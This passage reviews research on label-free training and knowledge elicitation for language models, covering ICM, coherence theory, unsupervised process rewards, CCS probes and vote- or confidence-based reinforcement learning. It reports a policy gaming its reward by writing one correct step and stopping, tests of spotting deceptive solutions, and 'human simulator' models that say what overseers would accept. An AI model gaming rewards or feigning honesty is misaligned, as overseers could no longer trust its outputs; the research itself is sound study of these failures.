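The results also depended on the amount of data. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as the original experiments used. With the full sets, fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 points, while the label-free baselines mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within two passes through the data. ICM had originally matched fine-tuning on a small set of golden labels, and the full sets would have given it a higher score to match. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size, so we don't know whether it would have matched that score.

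### Problems with reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results with the published code, even after confirming the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. The team would have needed the correct answers to know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them they had similar trouble. Alizadeh and colleagues did get good labels on about 2,000 moral judgements. The cause of the collapse is still unclear.

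The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem, because some information from the golden labels leaked into a supposedly label-free method. The dataset lists several answers to each question, and the consistency rule links answers according to whether their golden labels agree. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and several of the listed answers are wrong. The rule allows only two labellings for those answers, all True or all False. If the model is sure that one city is wrong, it gets the others right without knowing anything about them. The answers also contradict one another, which makes "all True" look implausible. This leak may account for part of the 90.9%.

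ICM also requires a lot of computation. Each step recomputes the probability of every label found so far, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of examples. At one step per label, 256 examples need about 33,000 runs and 2,560 need about 3.3 million. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

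The follow-up supports the claim that base models can already do these tasks, since such simple methods elicit the ability. But it weakens the case for ICM in particular and suggests that the datasets were too easy to distinguish good methods from mediocre ones. All four datasets have roughly balanced labels and clear right answers. A later paper on harder datasets, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that earlier evaluations may have been overoptimistic for this reason.

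### Why coherent answers might be true

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P is the pretrained model's probability for each answer given the earlier ones. This is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Its negative is the number of bits needed to transmit them to somebody who has the same model. Answers that follow from a few familiar principles need few bits, because the early ones make the later ones predictable.

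Choosing the best answer to each question separately may not give the best set of answers. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips. If we ask only about burgers, mustard (35%) is more common than mayonnaise (30%). If we ask about both foods together, mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others, and its coherence is higher (−1.74 compared with −2.51).

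ICM's mutual predictability is similar to coherence, but it conditions each answer on all the others, not just the earlier ones. The two measures agree in the example above, but they differ if only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both and each of the other combinations has 24.75%. Coherence is then higher for the common combinations, at −2.0 against −6.6. Mutual predictability is still higher for mayonnaise, because each mayonnaise answer implies the other with certainty, while mustard predicts ketchup only half the time. So ICM's score can be higher for an unlikely set of answers just because they support one another, which looks a lot like circular reasoning.

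An earlier method, introduced in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues, 2025), directly trained models to give answers with a high joint probability, averaged over different orders of the questions. On 13 language tasks, it raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 23 points over direct prompting, and it matched supervised fine-tuning on six of them. This training alone could lead a model to give every question the same label, so the method includes a bonus for using all the labels about equally often. The bonus suits a benchmark with balanced labels, but it could reduce accuracy where almost every correct label is False.

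#### From coherence to a guarantee

To connect coherence with accuracy, Qiu and colleagues use an idea from statistics called description-length regularisation. With enough candidate sets of answers, some will agree with the labelled examples by luck. Subtracting a penalty for every bit needed to describe a candidate makes such flukes less likely to win. If b is the number of bits that the pretrained model needs to describe the true answers, and N is the number of labelled examples, the winning candidate satisfies

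accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4b + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05. If the truth costs 100 bits, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80%. If it costs 1,000 bits, the guarantee drops to about 37%. The method is therefore on firmer ground when the model already finds the truth easy to predict.

According to the main theorem, the best model to measure the bits with is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers. The researchers argue that in practice this means a pretrained model. They acknowledge two limits. The theorem maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, so another method might still do better on ordinary problems. It also requires δ, the guarantee's chance of failure, to be extremely small. If the answers take 500 bits to describe, δ must be far below 2^−500, and such guarantees give only a very loose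 bound on accuracy.

The theory also assumes that the order of the questions does not affect the joint probability. This holds for ideal Bayesian reasoning but only approximately for prompts and fine-tuning.

A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee requires labelled examples, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that pretraining in effect already supplied them, so that maximising coherence under a pretrained model amounts to fitting old labels and new answers together. This is a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument. It would also explain how information about the correct answers got into the model, namely through the pretraining text. But that text also contains popular errors, which can have equally short descriptions.

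#### What the theory predicts

One prediction is that using too many unlabelled questions can lower accuracy while coherence keeps rising, especially in a narrow field where pretraining supplied few relevant examples. Some label-free baselines collapsed on the larger training sets, which fits this prediction, although the collapse could have had other causes.

In a small test of the approach, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to 100 grade-school problems, conditioning each answer on the model's answers to other problems. After 40 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6%. On separate test questions, it rose from about 30% to 40%. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking the highest of 40 noisy scores requires labels and exaggerates the peak. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with a different prompt,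 so the procedure may partly have made up for a weak starting prompt.

In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of answers. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the samples from the original prompt, which works rather like the drift penalty in reinforcement learning.

They also tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, when asked, convincing wrong ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. When the researchers instead measured how much related solutions helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. Because GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, it isn't clear that the same signal would catch mistakes or deception that arise in training.

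### Found labels as a reward for reasoning

ICM's classification experiments only cover judging text. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also trains models to solve problems and compares the results with RLVR. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It normally learns from expert annotations of where the first mistake occurs, or from labels derived from known answers. The paper's version, uPRM, locates the first mistake without either.

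Suppose a solution has three steps and a language model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 of being correct. The candidate positions then score as follows:

| First mistake | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.16 |

This scores one solution at a time. In uPRM, the model sees about 13 solutions in sequence, together with the proposed labels for the earlier ones, and training looks for labels that are probable as a group. As before, uninformative labels can score well. The joint score can be high when the labels place every solution's mistake in the first step, or when they mark no mistakes. Training penalizes a batch if more than about three-quarters of its labels fall into these two categories.

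On all four subsets of ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, uPRM's joint scoring of solutions beat the same language model judging them one by one. On the olympiad subset, joint scoring raised the score from 29.4 to 42.7. This score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

When the researchers used uPRM to choose the best of eight responses from a strong mathematics model, accuracy averaged 60.1% across three benchmarks. Nine supervised reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. At least one of the eight responses was correct 69.1% of the time, and none of the reward models came much closer to that limit than the others.

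In the reinforcement learning experiments, the team trained three Qwen2.5 models on competition problems and varied only the reward. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer key | 74.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| | uPRM | 73.2 | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answer key | 80.1 | 35.9 | 41.8 |
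| | uPRM | 82.9 | 37.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answer key | 70.0 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| | uPRM | 73.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |

Averaged over the benchmarks, uPRM was ahead of RLVR by 0.9, 1.7 and 4.1 points, so the label-free reward did at least as well in a direct comparison. However, the reward came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is larger than any of the models being trained and had already been through post-training. The researchers say this post-training used no labels for individual steps, but it may well have taught the model other things about mathematics. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model's knowledge, unlike in training on a model's own majority vote. The runs were also fairly short, at 532 updates.

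After about 100 updates, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that the absolute value leads to two cases, gave both equations and stopped without solving them, earning a reward of 0.99. The reward depended roughly on the worst step in the response, so a single safe step could score very well. The table uses the last version saved before this happened. The change can be detected without an answer key because responses suddenly become much shorter.

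A reward model trained on expert labels for the same solutions failed sooner and more crudely. Policies trained on it, alone or combined with an answer key, learned to give empty or almost empty responses, in some cases within 50 updates. To find out why, the researchers trained another reward model with the same supervised procedure, but on uPRM's labels instead of the experts'. The empty responses disappeared, although the policy now put its whole solution into one long step. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the labels, not from how the reward model was trained.

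## When the wanted concept is not the most salient one

ICM did no better than chance on the poem task, which was designed to be impossible. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept the pairs in which only one poem mentioned the sun. They counted that poem as the better one, but the prompt asked only which poem was better.

The model can presumably detect whether a poem mentions the sun, but it has no information that this is what the user cares about. Labels based on length, rhyme or mood would also follow a single idea, and nothing in the model or the poems marks the sun as the right one. This is the identification problem, in which many labellings of a dataset are coherent and a label-free method has to settle on one with no information about which the user wants. Just ten labelled pairs would rule out all but about one in 1,000 of the rules unrelated to the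 sun.

### Other features can be consistent too

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already made this argument against CCS, whose probes should give opposite verdicts on the "Yes" and "No" answers to a question. For any property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the CCS loss is zero. N questions have 2^N possible labellings, and all of them can reach zero loss in this way.

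The proof shows that such probes exist, but a simple linear probe may not be able to represent them, and training may not find them. To see what training does find, the researchers ran experiments on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they used CCS and two other label-free methods to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Sentiment accuracy, which had been high, fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, though not all, sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

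A more realistic version added a sentence to each review giving the opinion, chosen at random, of a character called Alice. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's, though the prompt described her as an expert with whom everyone agreed. The researchers also point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the one in the answer, rather than track her opinion.

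In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to name a text's topic, and the prompt's examples showed her always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly identified the correct topic.

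Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to exclude features like the added word, but not features that represent other people's beliefs. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

Wen and colleagues reply that ICM deals with this problem by also requiring labels to predict one another. This requirement excludes the vast majority of the 2^N labellings, which follow no pattern. It may not exclude a rival set of beliefs, because someone's view on taxes often helps predict their view on gun control.

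### Three kinds of difficult data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested label-free methods, such as CCS and bootstrapping, on more realistic data. It did not test ICM, but bootstrapping had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's on the earlier, easier datasets. It also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which were trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to harder tasks. These probes use labels, but none from the harder tasks.

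#### Features more salient than the truth

The first datasets contained a distracting feature. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

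A professor's opinion is normally good evidence, so the model may have relied on it rather than confused agreement with correctness. Without labels, no method could learn that this professor was right only half the time.

The results on political statements are harder to excuse because the prompts clearly stated which concept to judge. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress this in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the study. The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as intended. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except one kind of ensemble still matched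 political leaning better.

An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many politicians' claims are true. That could explain low accuracy, but not why the labels followed politics.

The same thing happened with comments on news sites. When the task was to label whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness. The researchers infer from these results that political leaning and toxicity are the more salient concepts. This explanation is plausible, but they had no separate measure of salience with which to test it.

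#### Unbalanced training sets

Someone looking for rare failures will have mostly normal examples to train on. This can cause a problem for CCS, which subtracts separate averages for the "Yes" and "No" texts to remove the effect of the answer word. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so the subtraction should remove truth too.

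CCS did much worse, as expected, when trained only on correct mathematics solutions. To the researchers' surprise, it did about as well as on balanced data, or better, when trained only on incorrect solutions, although the same argument applies there.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports worse results on a security task. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands for an assigned task, and the malicious sequences also downloaded and ran dummy malware. The score was AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75.

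The easy-to-hard probe never saw the training examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS had reached 0.75 on balanced data. The task may even have been easier than a real one. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so differences in style could have been enough to tell them apart.

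#### Questions with no factual answer

For the last test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this by drawing equally from both sets and computing the share of the total variance in scores that came from the mathematics solutions. This share is 100% if every opinion gets the same score, midway between correct and incorrect solutions, and 50% if the opinion scores vary just as the solution scores do.

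All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60% with Llama 3.1 70B, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the opinions and solutions have the same average score, a result of 60% means that the opinions' scores are spread about 82% as widely as the solutions' scores. According to Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapping eventually marked all the liberal opinions as correct. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, so its result is better evidence about the artificial mixture than about overconfidence.

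These tests used only two Llama models, which had to give a verdict without written reasoning. They also left out fine-tuning, which had given ICM its best results. A larger model that could check a political claim step by step might do better.

### Two attempted remedies

One remedy was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one would track the truth. The researchers added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, some pointing in random directions and others along the main directions in which the activations varied. In one version, they reversed the sign of any probe that disagreed with the running total on more than half of the examples before adding it. This prevents the probes from cancelling out, but it doesn't favour truth over any other concept that many probes share.

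The other remedy was to add easy labelled examples, which were number comparisons. A probe could be trained on both the CCS loss on the hard data and the correct labels for the comparisons. Alternatively, each probe's performance on the comparisons could determine its weight in an ensemble. With the settings used, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the comparisons got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. A probe that tracks political leaning should do no better than chance on the comparisons, so it should have little influence on the ensemble.

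Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation were the exception on LIAR, where they followed accuracy more closely than politics, but they still had the toxicity problem in the news comments. On the unbalanced security data, all the combined methods scored 0.75 or lower, so with the larger model they did worse than the plain easy-to-hard probe. None of them fixed the overconfident scores for political opinions.

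### Why nobody may notice

The researchers found all the failures so far because they had correct labels for the test data. Label-free methods are most useful where nobody has such labels, so their users cannot check accuracy in the usual way. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method detects the wrong concept, its users may not find out until it fails badly.

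A high score on the method's own measure does not mean it has found the wanted concept, because labels that follow politics can be just as coherent as labels that follow the facts. Neither does high confidence, as in the case of the political opinions. Testing the method first on a benchmark with known answers helps somewhat, but the benchmark may lack the distracting feature that causes errors in real use.

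### Truth and what people believe

For tasks beyond human ability, the most worrying distractor is what people believe. Suppose experts are right about 950 of 1,000 claims, and a method's labels reproduce their opinions exactly. The labels are 95% accurate, but they are wrong about all 50 claims where correct labels would have taught the experts something. If the experts also wrote the test's answer key, the measured accuracy would be 100%.

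Easy labelled examples, such as which of two numbers is larger, can't distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for what people believe, because people get them right. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to expect simple label-free methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, since these methods may fail wherever a salient and consistent human belief is wrong.

Researchers have discussed a version of this problem since 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the usual contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a model that answers questions about weather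 reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind but have no record of sunshine. A model that gives its best guess about sunshine and one that gives whatever the developers would accept can earn the same reward throughout training.

There is a proof that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. The proof does not show that dishonest models are likely. It also covers training with correct labels, so it gives no reason to prefer labelled training on questions that people cannot check.

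The evidence is mixed on whether real models represent truth separately from common belief. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that researchers have found in models' activations as consistency with the majority of training examples, which would count popular errors as true. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a truth probe with one that separates falsehoods people believed in a given era from falsehoods they did not, and the two probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. A model may therefore represent truth and common belief separately, but the researchers needed labelled statements to find either one.

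### How people can narrow the choice

Wen and colleagues say that ICM still needs people to supply a task description or a constitution (a written list of principles for the model's behaviour), because the method gives only limited control over the result. They propose using ICM to label which of two responses follows each principle better, and then training on those labels. People would also check whether the model interprets the principles as intended, with help from AI tools for reviewing its work.

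The results on LIAR show that a clear description is not always enough. A clear description does seem to have worked for ICM on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions compete with the truth, although some information about the correct labels leaked into that test. The training text also debunks many well-known misconceptions, so "myth or fact" may itself be a salient concept there.

People can also ask the model what its labels mean. In a comment on the post by Wen and colleagues, someone replicating ICM described doing this after every 100 calls to the model. On TruthfulQA, the model described its two groups as factually correct statements and myths. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it described the groups as restraint and assertiveness, which would warn a user who had wanted right and wrong. A model's explanation may not match how it assigned the labels, so a reviewer would still need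 to read some of the labeled examples. Reading a few dozen should be enough to expose labels that follow politics, but an expert reviewer will agree with labels that follow expert opinion, so may not notice the problem.

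## Training on the model's own votes and confidence

In 2025, several groups tried reinforcement learning with rewards based on either agreement among the model's own samples or its confidence while writing. Unlike most of the ICM experiments, this work trains models to solve problems, so we can compare the results directly with RLVR. In mathematics, they were often close to RLVR's, even when many of the votes were wrong.

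### Rewards from agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority-vote reward, 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the method trains on the questions of the test itself, without their answers. A softer version gives each response the share of samples that agree with it. If a₁, …, a_N are the final answers of N samples, then

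r(yᵢ) = (number of samples whose answer is aᵢ) / N

In the earlier group of 16, with five correct A's, eight B's and three C's, the majority vote gave the A's and C's the same advantage, −1. With the softer reward, each A gets −0.56, each B +0.94 and each C −1.57. Training still favours the wrong answer, B, but it penalises the runner-up, A, less than the majority vote did.

Matching answers are hard to count when they are sentences. EMPO, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), clusters a question's responses by meaning and rewards each response with its cluster's share of the total. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%.

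### Rewards from confidence

Confidence rewards need no final answer, so they also work for code. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Let p_t be this distribution at position t, V the vocabulary and T the length of the response. The main versions are:

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) | Intuitor |
| Token entropy, averaged | −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) | RENT |
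| Token entropy, summed | −Σ_t H(p_t) | EM-RL-token |
| Sequence log-probability | Σ_t log p_t(y_t) | EM-RL-sequence |

The entropy of p is H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v). KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| p(v)) measures how far p is from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability. Both sums run over the whole vocabulary V.

Self-certainty and entropy can rank distributions differently by confidence. Suppose there are only four tokens. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.0998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the entropy is 0.33 and the self-certainty is 3.82. The first distribution is more confident by entropy, where lower means more confident, but the second has higher self-certainty because that measure depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

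The sequence log-probability, which Huang and colleagues used to select responses, is biased toward short ones. Another method that He and colleagues list uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm.

### One training step with votes

TTRL changes only how GRPO gets its rewards. The settings below are those of Zuo and colleagues, and the counts are an invented example of a hard problem:

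1. Sample 64 responses to a question. Suppose six agree on a wrong answer, two give the right answer, and the other 56 are scattered over many other wrong answers.
2. Take the most common answer as the label. Here it is the wrong answer with six votes.
3. Keep 32 of the responses for training, to save computation. Suppose three of these have the winning answer, one has the right answer, and 28 have other wrong answers.
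4. Give the three winners a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.094 and the standard deviation 0.29, so each winner gets an advantage of +3.11 and every other response gets −0.32.
5. Update the weights with these advantages, together with those from the other questions in the batch.

When the question comes up again, the updated model votes again, so the label can change during training.

### Results beside training on true answers

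On the 2024 AIME, TTRL raised the single-try accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, but on GPQA it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues also trained the same model on the MATH-500 questions with their true answers, and the two learning curves were close together. Because both runs used the test questions for training, this result doesn't show how well either trained model would do on new problems.

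Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, close to its 22.3% on the hardest. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. The untrained model had apparently been producing a lot of unnecessary text. A later section discusses gains of this kind further.

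Other groups trained on one set of problems and tested on another. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty, and trained models with it on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the EM-RL rewards on 35,000 mathematics questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent. All results in a row come from training on the same questions, and a dash means the comparison was not made.

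| Model and test | Starting model | Votes | Confidence | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.6 | – | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 | 67.4 | – | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 43.6 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics benchmarks | 24.9 | 40.7 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 40.6 | – | 41.0 | 52.0 |

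The first four rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the last two from Agarwal and colleagues. The true-answer results in the last two rows come from RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO scored 42.1%, slightly below the 42.9% for token entropy. The votes in that row used the softer reward.

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding true answers on the Qwen models, but it hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained 11 points when true answers were used on the same questions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence is less reliable because it lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models have before reinforcement learning. Their rewards also didn't help with predicting a particular person's values, where accuracy stayed at about 66%. They used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run.

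In Intuitor's best-known result, training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics alone raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%. But Intuitor scored only 8.1% without a drift penalty, and it was within a point of GRPO with the larger 7B and 14B models.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares RENT with other label-free rewards and with a reward for correct formatting, but not with training on true answers. The gains it reports therefore don't show how close RENT comes to RLVR.

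Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, later ran the main methods under the same settings. They trained three models on MATH and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Starting model | TTRL | Intuitor | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 36.1 |
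| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 43.8 |

Training on the model's own votes recovered 83% to 98% of the gain from training on true answers. Intuitor recovered about 90% on the Qwen models but only 8% on the Llama model. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger gain for the same Llama model, but on fewer benchmarks. Each score in the table comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so the table doesn't show any later decline.

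Lu and colleagues' own reward compares responses on several parts of their self-certainty distributions, from the most certain tokens to the least certain. The two Qwen models trained with it scored 39.2% and 45.3% at their final checkpoints, higher than with GRPO using true answers. A more accurate reward can't explain this lead, since no reward is more accurate than the true answers. The GRPO runs may have ended before reaching their best possible scores, or models may learn faster from a reward that scores the whole response.

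The largest known gap between training on a model's own votes and training on true answers comes from a stronger base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) trained it on the same problems with each reward. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from about 52% to 71% with votes and to 86.5% with true answers.

### Wrong votes and right rewards

When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards were more accurate because a wrong label still gives the correct reward, 0, to every wrong response that disagrees with it, an effect they call a "lucky hit".

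In the invented example above, the label is wrong, but 28 of the 32 rewards are correct. If 37% of the questions have the right label and the other 63% look like this example, the share of correct rewards is 0.37 + 0.63 × 28/32, or about 92%. A wrong label can still give mostly correct rewards only when the wrong answers are scattered. The base model's answers were scattered on the AIME, where its most common answer made up 16.6% of the total.

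However, rewards can be mostly correct without improving the model. The base model was wrong about 87% of the time, so giving every response a reward of 0 would also have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. In the example, training makes only three responses more likely, all of them wrong, and makes the correct one less likely. Lucky hits can therefore explain why most rewards are correct, but not why training on this question would help.

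### Looking at the whole batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, start from a result that is hard to explain one question at a time. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only sharpened the answers to each question separately, the most common answer would stay the same and maj@64 would hardly change. (The starting figure was low for this model. Ji and colleagues got 78.9% on the same benchmark by voting over just 16 samples, so prompts and sampling settings may account for part of the rise.)

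Their explanation starts from the shared weights discussed earlier. Each question in a batch has its own gradient, the direction in which its rewards would move the weights, and the update is the sum of these gradients. Replacing true answers with votes changes the gradients only for questions where the vote is wrong.

A question's own gradient contributes little to the change in the model's responses to that question. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient did. With 128 questions in a batch, each question's own gradient accounted for 0.13% of the change in the model's output on it. The share was 0.09% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64 questions in a batch.

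The measure of change in these tests grows with the square of the step, which makes the shares look especially small. A share of 0.13% means that the question's own gradient alone would move the output about 4% as far as the whole batch does, so most of the movement still comes from the other questions.

In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update based on majority votes still pushed the model toward the correct answer on 82% of them. Nearly all of that push came from other questions in the batch, and it was about as strong as in an update based on true answers.

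### Shrinkage and misdirection

Whether wrong votes do harm then depends on how their errors add up. Wilson and colleagues split the update from votes into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

Here G_true is the update from true answers and E is perpendicular to it. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. It mostly acts like a lower learning rate. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, and only this part changes the direction of the update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

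cos = (1 − β) / √[(1 − β)² + R²]

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. After 20 training steps with votes, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24. This gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees.

Errors in unrelated directions largely cancel. The sum of 100 such errors of equal length is only about 10 times as long as one of them, compared with 100 times if they all point the same way. The true gradients partly share a direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch size, while the sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the batch size. Quadrupling a large batch therefore halves the combined error relative to the combined true gradient.

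The exact relation is

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction with a wrong vote. s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the error and true gradient vectors, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the vectors within each group align. If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, regardless of how many votes are wrong, but if ρ_e is positive, some misdirection remains at any batch size.

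To measure the alignment, the researchers computed a compressed gradient for every response, which let them apply different rewards to the same responses. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the true gradients of two questions was 0.022 when the vote was right and 0.007 when it was wrong. The average cosine between the errors from votes was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

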